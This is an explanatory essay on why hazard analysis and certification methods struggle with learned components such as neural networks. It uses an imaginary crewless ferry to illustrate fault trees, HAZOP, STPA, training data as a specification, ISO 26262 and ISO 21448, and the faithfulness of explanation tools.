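# Why hazard analysis of learning systems is hard: unreadable models and verification that must continue during learning

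## How hazard analysis works and what a learned component is

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the safeguards against them. Engineers do it before an accident happens, preferably while they can still change the design. It is routine in aviation, nuclear power, chemical processing, medical devices and the car industry. Engineers developed the methods for machines whose parts they could take out and examine, and for programs written line by line. Many newer cars, ships, aircraft and robots also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

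### A ferry with no crew

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology has been developing a small passenger ferry with no crew on board for a harbour canal in Trondheim. The canal is about 100 metres wide, and the crossing takes about a minute. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, explain why this short trip is still difficult. Commercial and leisure boats share the canal, and tourists in kayaks may never have heard of the international collision regulations that the ferry follows. If passengers have to leave the ferry halfway across, there is no crew to lead them. An operator on shore watches the crossings closely at first, and the developers expect the operator to watch less closely once the system has proved reliable.

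The examples below use an imaginary ferry on the same canal, with two learned components. Its camera system turns images into a list of the objects ahead and their positions. Its braking rule uses that list and the ferry's speed to set the braking force. The shore operator can override both components and stop the ferry.

### Hazards, risks and the order of work

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in bad enough circumstances. The ferry is in such a state when it moves at cruising speed with a kayak inside its stopping distance, even if the kayaker paddles clear. Aviation uses the word more broadly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counts any condition or object that could contribute to an accident, which would include the kayak itself. ICAO's *STPA* (2024) gives both definitions. The narrower one keeps attention on what designers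 can control, since they can set the ferry's speed but have little control over kayakers.

Risk combines how likely a hazardous event is with how bad its consequences would be. The simplest measure is the expected loss, R = Σ pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of event i and cᵢ is the size of the harm. A ferry bumping the quay every month and a ferry capsizing once in a thousand years could have the same R, and Ramos and colleagues leave open whether expected loss is a relevant measure at all. Safety also differs from reliability. A ferry's brake can be reliable, working perfectly on every command, and still stop the ferry in the path of a tour boat.

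The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, divides the usual order of work into eight steps. For the ferry they would run like this:

1. Find the hazards and their causes: the ferry closes on a kayak too fast to stop, because the camera system missed it or because the brake failed.
2. Rate each risk by likelihood and consequence, so that the worst get attention first.
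3. Choose safeguards, such as a lower speed in summer or a second sensor.
4. Write safety requirements that someone can test, for instance that the ferry stops within eight metres from cruising speed.
5. Design and build the system to meet those requirements.
6. Verify and validate it.
7. Maintain it, and watch its performance in service for anomalies and wear.
8. Document everything, including later changes, and obtain a certificate where the industry or the law demands one.

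Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. If the ferry must stop within eight metres, engineers verify this by measuring its stopping distance and finding that it is seven. Validation checks that the requirements and the finished system suit the real purpose, and eight metres may be far too long on a canal where kayaks cut across the bow. Some of the monitoring in step seven can be automated with a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the system operates and responds if the system violates a condition. One example is a simple circuit that cuts the engine when radar detects anything within five metres.

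The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, every claim needs supporting evidence and reasoning. For the ferry, the top claim might be that it carries twelve passengers across this canal with acceptable risk. Claims about the brake, the cameras and the operator would support it, and test records would support those claims.

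The operational design domain spells out the "stated use". It lists the conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which the designers mean the system to work safely. For the ferry, these are this canal, in daylight, without ice, in wind below a set limit. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, note that shipping has a related term, the operational envelope, which also covers operation under human control. A system can still cause problems inside its domain. In June 2022 more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street, within their permitted conditions, and blocked traffic for a couple of hours until employees came to move them. Stopping in mid-canal could leave the ferry in front of a cargo boat, even though designers often treat stopping as the safe response to trouble.

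### Methods for finding hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each way each part could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. The ferry's brake could jam open, jam shut or respond slowly, and each of these failures gets its own row in a table. NASA relied on FMEA for years. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and the agency avoided such estimates until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

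Fault tree analysis works in the other direction. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes how the engineer starts with one unwanted event, works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and joins them with logic gates. Suppose the event is "the ferry hits a kayak in its path". In this example, with invented figures, the brake fails in 1 encounter out of 10,000, the camera system misses the kayak in 1 out of 1,000, and the shore operator is inattentive in 1 out of 10. A missed kayak leads to a collision only if the operator is also inattentive, so an AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, giving 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Either a failed brake or an uncorrected miss is enough for a collision, so an OR gate combines their probabilities, giving 1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.0001), or about 2 in 10,000.

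A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a team from several disciplines examines a design one section at a time. The technique began in chemical plants, and Rausand (2005) describes its later extension to complex operations and software. The team combines a quantity with guide words such as none, more, less, reverse and other than. For "braking force", this gives deviations such as no braking, too much, too little, or thrust in the wrong direction. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and missing protection. The team should meet early enough to influence the design, but it needs a fairly complete design to discuss. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes an international standard for the procedure, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

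Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem and has four steps. First, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. On the ferry, the shore operator is above the braking rule, which is above the brake. Third, they ask when giving or withholding each command would be unsafe, including when it would come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Fourth, they look for scenarios in which an unsafe command could occur or a good one could have no effect. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, also includes writing safety requirements in this last step.

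FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP share a model of accidents in which something fails or departs from its intended value and a chain of events follows. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that many accidents involve no broken part. Engineers knew that the sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs would give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software requirements. The software registered the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

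Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. They are its leading advocates, so readers may want to discount this somewhat. ICAO notes that STPA does not precisely guide users in assessing or quantifying risks.

Fault trees do produce figures, but multiplying the probabilities assumes that each one stays the same whatever the other parts do. This assumption fails for human operators, who watch a reliable system less closely, so a better camera system may well make the operator less attentive. Thieme and colleagues recount a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car detected a pedestrian only 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The car did not slow down, and the driver who should have taken over was looking at her phone.

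### How training sets the weights

A neural network, the usual kind of learned component, is a long calculation. Numbers go in (for an image, the brightness and colour of each pixel) and pass through layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that determine what it does. A vision network can have millions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless.

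Training is repeated correction. Someone collects images of the canal and marks the kayaks in them. Given an image with a kayak, the network puts out, say, a probability of 0.3 that one is there. A formula measures how wrong this is. Engineers call the result the loss, which has nothing to do with the losses in STPA, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability for the right answer, here −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

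w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The same image might now get a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 1.05. After very many such steps over the whole collection of images, the network picks out most kayaks, though nobody has written a rule about what a kayak looks like.

The braking rule needs a different training procedure because nobody can label the correct braking force for every instant of a crossing. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points for a smooth, punctual crossing and a heavy penalty for a collision. Training shifts the weights towards actions that scored well. The National Academies warn that such controllers can be highly effective and still be unstable enough to crash.

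An ordinary component has a written specification. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification, and no set of examples covers every input it could receive. A component can also learn the wrong pattern from good examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Problems arise when the surroundings change. If the developers photographed the canal only in summer, the camera system faces a distribution shift in November, meaning that the data it receives in use differs from the data it was trained on.

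### Learning before release and learning in service

Offline learning ends before release. The developers freeze the weights, so the ferry that carries passengers in August runs on the same weights that the inspectors tested in May. The model's outputs still vary from day to day, but only because the images vary.

Periodic retraining repeats offline learning. The developers collect new images over the winter, train again and release a new version with new weights. The National Academies consider such a loop a requirement for any system that works in an open world, where new things keep turning up. When a new type of vehicle appears on the roads, for example, the makers of a driverless car have to gather data on it, retrain the perception system and adapt the car's path planning.

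Online learning changes a system's weights while it is in service. If the ferry's braking rule learned online, it would change after each crossing, and by evening the ferry would be running on weights that nobody had tested. Retraining at least gives reviewers a fixed version to examine before each release.

### The problem as experts put it in 2019

At the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety, held in Trondheim in March 2019 with 47 specialists from universities and industry, one group discussed risk assessment methods and found that likelihoods were the hardest part. The consequences of an accident stay mostly the same when software takes over from a crew, but estimating its likelihood requires knowing how the software can fail. With self-learning software, Ramos and colleagues report, "there is no clear rule-based algorithm to examine". This may make it difficult to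 evaluate the hazards systematically, and therefore to calculate the risk.

The least supported figure in the ferry's fault tree is the camera system's 1 in 1,000. An engineer can take the brake's figure from the records of other brakes of the same make, but no such records exist for a network that finished training last month and will have different weights next month. Still, the group's statement is expert opinion from a discussion, without experimental support, and it depends on how far three assumptions of traditional review fail.

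Traditional review assumes that a reviewer can read the design. The workshop expressed mixed views on this. Its verification group listed readable code as one advantage of replacing a human operator, since nobody can inspect an operator's brain to predict a response. But the same group remarked that people often do not understand how neural networks produce their output. Engineers call a system a black box when they can judge it only by its inputs and outputs, because its inner workings are hidden or nobody understands them. The ferry's developers have every line of code and every weight, so nothing is hidden from them. A rarely used term for their situation is black code, meaning code that a person can read in full without learning what the system will do.

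Reviewers also use past failures to predict future ones. Brakes wear out in similar ways, so a record of their failures gives a failure rate. Software fails because a programmer made a mistake or because it meets circumstances the designers did not foresee, not because it wears out, and Ramos and colleagues conclude that its history cannot supply a failure rate. This seems too strong for frozen software in steady surroundings. If the same mix of situations keeps recurring, failures will occur at a fairly steady rate, even though each has a fixed cause. The record loses its predictive value when the weights or the surroundings change.

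Finally, reviewers approve the system they saw, assuming that it will not change. An update, learning in service, or a move to a place where people behave differently can alter what a system is able to do, so that it no longer meets criteria it met before. The workshop therefore favoured continuous verification, which means repeating the checks or keeping them running throughout a system's life. If the ferry's weights are frozen between releases, its reviewers know when the next check is due, but if its braking rule learns online, they have to decide how much change to allow before they check again.

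## What a reviewer can learn from the code of a trained network

Suppose the ferry's developers give a reviewer full access to the program that runs the camera network, the program that trained it, the images, and the file of weights. Whether this helps depends on why the system was hard to understand. Engineers use "black box" for several obstacles to understanding, and access removes only some of them.

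### Secrecy, lack of skill and unreadable weights

Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) uses "black box" for a network whose owner does not disclose its architecture, training procedure or training data, either to protect a trade secret or to make attacks harder. The paper shows that an outsider can recover some of these details by sending the network inputs and studying the outputs. The recovered details helped the researchers build better adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that the network gets them wrong. For a safety reviewer, the remedy is simple in principle, since a regulator can make disclosure a condition of approval.

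Some reviewers, such as a harbour inspector who has spent twenty years on hulls and engines, may be unable to read a program. Ramos and colleagues point out that regulators have to understand how developers verified a system before they can certify it. This skill gap is older than learned components. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators traced both crashes to sensor failures affecting a new program that automatically adjusted the pitch of the nose. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, mention this as a case where the regulators' lack of technical capacity was clear. The program was ordinary code that a competent reader could have followed, and authorities can hire or train such readers.

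Disclosure and expertise don't help a reviewer much when a network's behaviour depends on its learned weights. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students in deep learning courses understand this code. Anyone with the trained network can also compute and inspect every quantity inside it, so in one sense it is fully described. But people understand what the network has learned far less well than they understand the code that trained it.

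*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) attributes the opacity of machine learning systems to how they are developed. Developers choose the general form of the system, such as a deep network or a decision tree, but training sets the weights, so the developers do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Networks often learn abstract properties of their environment that do not correspond neatly to individual weights. *Deep Learning* (2018) notes that quantities inside a network also lack the descriptive names programmers can give variables, such as "last_character_typed", and have only a position, such as node i in layer j.

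A reviewer can easily examine a trained network's structure, but rarely finds a usable reason there for a particular decision. Winfield (2017), in *Part 1* of a series of blog posts, overstates the difficulty by writing that it is impossible to find out why a network makes a particular decision by examining its structure.

"Black box" can refer to secrecy or to unreadable weights. The working label "black code" refers only to the weights, and it is slightly misleading because people do understand the code. The distinction between secrecy and unreadability matters for policy because an agency that treated every black box as a secrecy problem would write disclosure rules, receive a file of several million numbers, and still not know how the ferry responds to kayaks.

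### One program, two ferries

A braking rule with a single weight shows the difficulty in its smallest form. The ferry brakes if

v − w·d > 0

where v is its speed in metres per second, d is the distance in metres to the nearest object ahead, and w is the weight that training has set. The ferry is moving at 4 m/s and a kayak is 50 metres ahead. With w = 0.07 the left side is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the ferry brakes. With w = 0.09 it is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the ferry carries on. The two programs are identical to the last character.

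If the reviewer also has the weight, this particular rule is quite clear. Rearranging it shows that the ferry brakes when d is less than v/w. At 4 m/s, that distance is about 57 metres for the first weight and 44 metres for the second. Neither weight is dangerous if the ferry needs seven metres to stop from that speed, but a weight of 0.6 would be, because braking would start at 6.7 metres.

The reviewer can interpret this weight, even though it is just a number, because it is the only one and the formula is simple enough to solve for the distance. In the camera system, each output depends on millions of weights through many layers, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others and on the image. Nobody can rearrange that calculation to find the distance at which the ferry detects a kayak.

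### Inspection, tracing and coverage

In a code inspection, colleagues read a program and look for mistakes. In a handwritten braking rule, they might find a line that makes the ferry brake for anything closer than 30 metres, and they could argue about whether 30 is enough. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and much the same loops could find tumours in X-rays. Inspectors can find an incorrect multiplication in these loops, but they cannot tell from the code that the camera system mistakes kayaks for driftwood. Counting bugs does not help either. Ramos and colleagues observe that most methods for estimating software reliability look at the number of bugs left in the code, whatever their effect. A weight of 0.6 in the ferry's network would not count as a bug.

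Requirements tracing links every safety requirement to a part of the design, to lines of code and to tests. Reviewers follow the links forwards to check that each requirement has been implemented, and backwards to check that each piece of code serves a requirement, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. In the camera system, the requirements to detect kayaks and to detect swimmers both lead to the whole network. Losing the backward direction is more serious, because a reviewer cannot tell what a given group of weights is for. The system that relied on snow to recognise bears had such an unwanted function, and a reviewer would not have found it by reading the code.

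Researchers may sometimes work out what a part of a network does. But Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) warn in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that this internal structure emerges from training and is unstable. Retraining with slightly different data can change it arbitrarily, and researchers would then have to repeat their analysis.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, such as the share of lines that have run or the share of branches that have gone both ways. A low figure means that some code remains untested. For the one-weight rule, two tests at 4 m/s, one with a kayak at 30 metres and one with a kayak at 80, give 100 per cent coverage. The ferry brakes in the first test and not in the second, so every line runs and both outcomes occur. The results are the same for any weight from 0.05 to just under 0.133, including w = 0.07 and w = 0.09, although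 ferries with those two weights behave differently at 50 metres.

In a full network, coverage reaches its maximum even sooner. One image passes through every layer, and the non-linear step, which typically replaces negative numbers with zero, will usually receive both positive and negative numbers. A single photograph of an empty canal may therefore give full coverage.

Testers could measure coverage by the network's units instead of its lines of code, and require that the tests switch each unit on and off at least once. This would at least reveal parts of the network that no test had activated. But a network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Even if most of them can never occur, tests that switch every unit both ways can easily miss a combination in which the network overlooks a kayak.

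### Training data as a specification

Car makers usually organise safety work along a V. On the left side, developers refine the requirements into an architecture and then into individual software units. On the right, they test the units, then the assembled software, then the whole against its requirements. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, note that the left side assumes a complete specification at every level, so that reviewers can check each refinement against the one above. A learned component has a training set instead of that specification, and the training set is always incomplete.

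The one-weight rule shows what "incomplete" means here. Unlike the ferry's full braking rule, this simple yes-or-no rule can learn from marked examples. Suppose a captain marks two examples at 4 m/s, braking for a kayak at 30 metres and not braking for one at 80. Training could end at a weight of 0.07 or 0.09, and both fit the examples. The examples don't determine whether the ferry should brake at 50 metres, so the outcome may depend on the random weight at which training started. A third example, braking at 50 metres, would exclude every weight of 0.08 or more, but the ferry could still start braking anywhere between 50 and 80 metres. A few more examples would narrow the range for one weight, but a network with millions of weights has vastly more ways to fit the same images and behave differently on others.

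A good score on the training data is therefore weak evidence. Salay and colleagues remark that training is not verification, because it aims to fit the model to those examples as closely as the model's form and the learning algorithm allow. The score is even weaker evidence about rare situations, because failures in them barely change it. Suppose the developers collect 100,000 images that faithfully represent the canal's traffic, and five of them show kayaks crossing the bow at dusk. Failing on all five would add only 0.005 percentage points to the network's error rate.

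More data helps, but Salay and colleagues doubt that it can reduce errors enough at high risk levels, because the number of possible situations grows too fast. If the canal varied in just ten respects, such as light, rain and type of boat, with five settings for each, there would be almost ten million combinations.

Developers can still state the general requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to a hazard. They can also write requirements for the data. For the ferry, they might require 2,000 images of kayaks at dusk, including some from behind and some in rain. A reviewer can check this by counting the images and looking at them, but can't check the weights that way.

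Developers cannot write down a full definition of a pedestrian. Evidence suggests that people's own categories depend partly on rules and partly on examples, so a learned component may be the only practical way to recognise a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues recommend treating functions differently according to whether someone can specify them completely. The standard can require conventional programming for functions that can be fully specified, and should permit learning for the rest. For learned functions, it should also ask for partial specifications, for instance that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, which a program can use to discard false detections. By this test, the ferry's camera system has to be learned, but its braking rule perhaps should not be, since an engineer can calculate a safe braking distance from the speed.

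### The car standard, technique by technique

Salay and colleagues examined the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Later standards deal with learned components more directly, but the analysis is still a useful count of what a traditional review loses. The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, and recommends or highly recommends particular techniques at each grade. Its part on software lists 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to single software units. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 by whether they would work on a learned component.

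| Technique | What engineers do in ordinary software | Verdict of Salay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis | Test inputs at the edges of the permitted range | Applies unchanged |
| Error guessing | Test inputs that experience suggests will cause trouble | Applies unchanged |
| Fault injection | Break something on purpose and observe the effect | Applies unchanged, for instance by cutting links or altering weights at random |
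| Walk-through | Lead colleagues through the code step by step | Needs adapting, because the network is not transparent |
| No multiple use of variable names | Keep one name for one thing | Does not apply |

About 14 of the 34 unit-level techniques (40 per cent) did not apply at all. Most of those that applied unchanged treat the component as a black box, so they work regardless of how it was built. Testing is therefore largely unaffected, while code review is affected most. The highly recommended techniques that still applied were mainly for the lower hazard grades, so the gap was widest at the higher grades, where the standard is strictest.

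The forty per cent figure counts techniques and doesn't measure how much each contributes to safety. A rule about variable names, for example, prevents a kind of confusion that cannot arise among weights, so a network doesn't need it. The classification also rests on the judgement of three researchers. They proposed that the standard should state the purpose of each technique and leave the means open. The rule about names exists to make software clearer to human readers, so the standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. Someone would still have to show that a technique makes a network clearer.

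The count also assumes that learned components are single units in an architecture that people have programmed. The ferry is built this way. Its camera system passes its braking rule a list of objects and positions, which a reviewer can compare with the canal. Some developers have instead trained one network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Salay and colleagues argue that the layers of such a network are a generic machine for executing whatever training produces, not units in the standard's sense. In some cases the training set also has to be exponentially larger. They recommended that the standard not encourage this approach.

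Engineers in the industry reached similar conclusions. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and held monthly workshops with Swedish automotive experts, in a project that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. Borg and colleagues single out two of the standard's demands, source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, as not applicable. Salay and colleagues were slightly less harsh, as they thought engineers could adapt the walk-through.

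The workshops are better evidence of what practitioners worried about than of how many held each view. Borg and colleagues say that this half of their work favoured relevance to industry over rigour and would be hard to replicate. Participants also discussed published research during the workshops, so their agreement with it was not independent. The project mostly recommended measures outside the network, including borrowing methods from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation, and building a "safety cage", a set of checks around the learned component.

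### What code review still catches

A network needs a lot of ordinary software around it, and mistakes in that software can be as dangerous as a bad weight. Reviewers could find all of the following by reading the ferry's code.

If the camera system fails to measure a distance, it may pass on the special value "not a number". In the usual computer arithmetic, testing whether this value is greater than zero gives false, so the ferry would not brake when the distance to the kayak was missing. Another program might supply distances in feet to a rule that expects metres, and the ferry with w = 0.07 would start braking at 17 metres instead of 57. Developers often round weights so that a network fits on a smaller computer. If they kept only one decimal place, 0.07 would become 0.1, and the ferry would no longer brake for the kayak at 50 metres.

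A simple rule can also have the wrong form, whatever its weight. Under constant braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, but in the one-weight rule the distance at which braking starts grows only in proportion to the speed. With w = 0.5, a ferry moving at 4 m/s starts to brake at 8 metres and needs 7 to stop. At 5 m/s it starts at 10 metres and needs almost 11. A reviewer who knows some physics could notice this error without seeing the weight.

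Hardware faults can damage good weights after training. Thieme and colleagues describe bit-flips, in which cosmic radiation, heat or an unsteady voltage changes a single binary digit in a computer's memory or processor. In the standard 32-bit format, changing one particular digit of 0.07 turns it into 1.12, and the ferry would not brake until the kayak was less than four metres away. Network architectures differ in how well they withstand such faults, so they suggest extensive fault injection experiments. A reviewer can check in the code whether the program regularly compares the weights in memory with a protected copy.

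Salay and colleagues point out that a random change to a connection in a working network is a conventional fault in the software that runs it, although it looks like a fault of the network. The faults peculiar to machine learning lie in the choice of layers, the learning algorithm and the training set. A reviewer can also find signs of some of these in readable code. For example, the training program might use the same photographs for training and testing, which would make the test results misleadingly good.

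### Is a network easier to inspect than a person?

The verification group at the 2019 workshop in Trondheim argued that people can inspect code but not an operator's brain, which is a fair argument for conventional programs. Another group there noted that developers can prove that simple "if-then-else" structures work correctly, but that such methods were not yet available for machine learning. Researchers have since proved some properties of some networks, but proving a property doesn't mean understanding the code.

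The comparison with a brain still holds for networks, but less strongly, because engineers can run tests on a network that they cannot run on a shore operator. They can copy it, give it the same image a thousand times, change one weight and record every number inside it. But these are experiments, so the reviewer is still studying inputs and outputs, though with better instruments. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* suggests that the two cases are alike, since a brain also stores what it learns from the world as a distributed pattern of changed connections, which is very hard to understand.

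That likeness can be used to argue for leniency, since authorities license ship's officers without reading their brains and accept training, an examination and general human experience as sufficient. One reason to demand more of a network is that examiners, being people, know a good deal about how people fail. They can expect an officer who recognises a red kayak to recognise a blue one, but they can't take this for granted with a network, so an examination of the same length gives less assurance. Ramos and colleagues also note that human operators can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, while an autonomous system needs a planned response.

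*Deep Learning* treats opacity as less of a problem than many critics do. If a system is robust and self-contained, it may not matter that nobody can see how it works. It could matter a great deal when the network is part of a larger system and engineers need to find a fault. The ferry is such a system. After a near miss, the developers of a conventional program could look for the faulty line, correct it and explain the correction to the inspectors. The developers of a learned camera system can add images of similar kayaks, retrain it and test whether the problem has gone, but they may never learn what caused it.

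### Explanation tools and how far to trust them

Explanation tools are meant to show why a trained network gives a particular output. To make a heat map, for example, software calculates how much a small change in each pixel of an image would raise or lower the network's output for "kayak", much as the training program calculates slopes for the weights. It then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Colour on the hull and paddle is reassuring, but colour on the water may mean that the network is relying on the background, as with the snow behind the bear. Interpretability researchers look further inside the network, for instance for groups of units that respond to recognisable things such as paddles.

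Another approach replaces the network with rules that people can read. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes a method that evolves rule sets to imitate a network's outputs, even when the original training data are no longer available. Rules that imitate the network can perform better than rules fitted directly to the data, because they pick up less of the noise. The method also favours short rule sets, which are easier to read and may handle unfamiliar data better, sometimes even better than the network does. The paper concludes that black-box systems can be made explainable, and recommends the method to safety-critical industries.

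This answers the claim that nobody can turn a network into readable logic. But if the rules do better than the network on unfamiliar data, they must be giving different outputs, so they don't describe what the network does in those cases. Developers can discard the network and use the rules to steer the ferry, in which case reviewers can read the logic that controls it. Or they can keep the network and treat the rules as an approximate description, which may be least accurate in the unfamiliar situations that reviewers care about most.

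An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network really does. For a set of rules, the obvious measure is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. If they agree on 99 per cent of 10,000 encounters with kayaks, they disagree on 100. At the miss rate in the ferry's fault tree, 1 in 1,000, the network overlooks only ten of those kayaks. Rules that classify all ten as detected could still score 99 per cent. Thieme and colleagues describe the same mismatch for AI methods in general, where people call a 99 per cent accurate algorithm good but risk analysis deals in probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller.

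A high score also depends on which conditions the testers chose. The rule "Brake for anything closer than 57 metres" describes the ferry with w = 0.07 almost perfectly if every test takes place at 4 m/s. At 2 m/s the ferry brakes only within 29 metres, so a reader of the rule would wrongly expect it to brake for a kayak at 40 metres.

Heat maps need different tests. One is to paint over the coloured pixels and see whether the network still classifies the image as a kayak. If it does, those pixels were not essential. Another is to scramble the weights, which erases what the network learned, and make a new map. If the new map is nearly the same, the original cannot have been showing what the network learned.

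People who ask for explanations often want them for a different purpose. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at a 2024 workshop in the same series as the Trondheim one recommended explainable AI so that users would understand a system's behaviour and trust it to the right degree. They also worried about operators relying too much on automation. A clear but unfaithful explanation would make that worse, because the shore operator would trust the ferry more even though it was no safer. Human explanations have a similar weakness. Ramos and colleagues remark that people who act on intuition can still give reasons afterwards, although no reasoning produced the action.

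Explanation tools can still help a reviewer find possible hazards to investigate. If a heat map suggests that the camera system relies on reflections in the water, the developers can photograph kayaks under cloud and see whether the system misses more of them. The result would be evidence about the network itself, even if the map was only roughly right. If the explanation is unfaithful, using it this way leads to an afternoon of unnecessary tests. But if a safety case uses the explanation to support a claim that the ferry detects kayaks, the same mistake could hide the hazard.

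## Finding the hazards of a system whose behaviour was learned

Analysts have to look for hazards before they know how a system will fail, and for ordinary machines they start from the design. The design of the ferry's camera system is a diagram of its layers, which doesn't show how the system could miss a kayak. The standard methods use the design in different ways, so they stop working at different steps when applied to a learned component.

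### Where each method gets stuck

FMEA requires a list of the ways each part can fail. For the camera system, an analyst can list wrong outputs, such as a missed kayak or a kayak reported on empty water, and trace what each would do to the ferry. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of tracing in its approach to learned components. The column for causes is harder to fill in. Engineers know from other brakes that rust or worn seals can make brakes jam. A network misses a kayak because of something in the image, and nobody has a list of the images on which it will fail.

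A fault tree divides an unwanted event into failures of smaller and smaller parts. The ferry's tree stops at "camera system misses the kayak" because the smaller parts are units and weights, all of which are working as built when the miss occurs. The analyst has to leave the miss as a single event and estimate its probability by testing.

A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. The designers intended the camera system as a whole to report every kayak, so the team can discuss "no report" or "late report". Inside the network, the team has no intended behaviour to compare against, because nobody intended the twelfth layer, for example, to do anything in particular.

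STPA gets furthest because analysts can identify the losses, the hazards, the control structure and the unsafe commands without knowing how a controller works inside. But in the last step, they have to explain why the braking rule would give an unsafe command, and they can't find the reason by reading the rule. They could try to examine every situation and every possible command instead, but *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that this quickly becomes too much to compute when speeds and distances vary continuously.

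### Harm without a fault

If the ferry's camera system misses a dark kayak against a low sun, no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. The car standard ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions. Its companion ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended function isn't good enough, which it calls a functional insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two kinds, insufficient specification and insufficient performance. The ferry's specification is insufficient if it lists kayaks and boats but not swimmers. If swimmers are listed but the camera system detects too few of them, its performance is insufficient.

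An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years because it causes harm only under a triggering condition, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes as a combination of conditions in the scene that makes a component's output dangerously wrong. For the ferry, this might be a low sun, a dark hull and calm water that reflects both. To cause harm, the wrong output must then pass through the rest of the system, and it may still do none if the ferry is already slowing down for the quay.

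ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Kayaks in glare are a known hazardous scenario once someone has seen the camera system miss one. A child on an inflatable flamingo may also be hazardous, but the scenario is unknown if nobody has photographed or thought of it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as the new part of the standard. The standard allows for situations that the training data do not cover and gives developers a procedure for reducing their number.

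According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), identifying a hazard in this procedure moves the scenario from unknown to known, and mitigating the hazard moves the scenario from unsafe to safe. Developers have to evaluate the risk of each known scenario. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they also have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the procedure to a learned component that brakes for pedestrians. If validation reveals a new hazardous scenario, the developers add it to the known list, and if too much risk remains, they change the function and its requirements.

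This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it doesn't provide a way to find cases like the flamingo. The sorting also holds only for one set of weights. Retraining the camera system on more images of glare could make it worse at dusk, so a scenario the developers had classified as safe could become hazardous without anyone noticing.

### A HAZOP of the training process

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend HAZOP to the steps that produce a network. Their method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels and applies HAZOP to each separately. They tried it on an underwater robot that uses cameras and an object-detection network to find a dock and park there.

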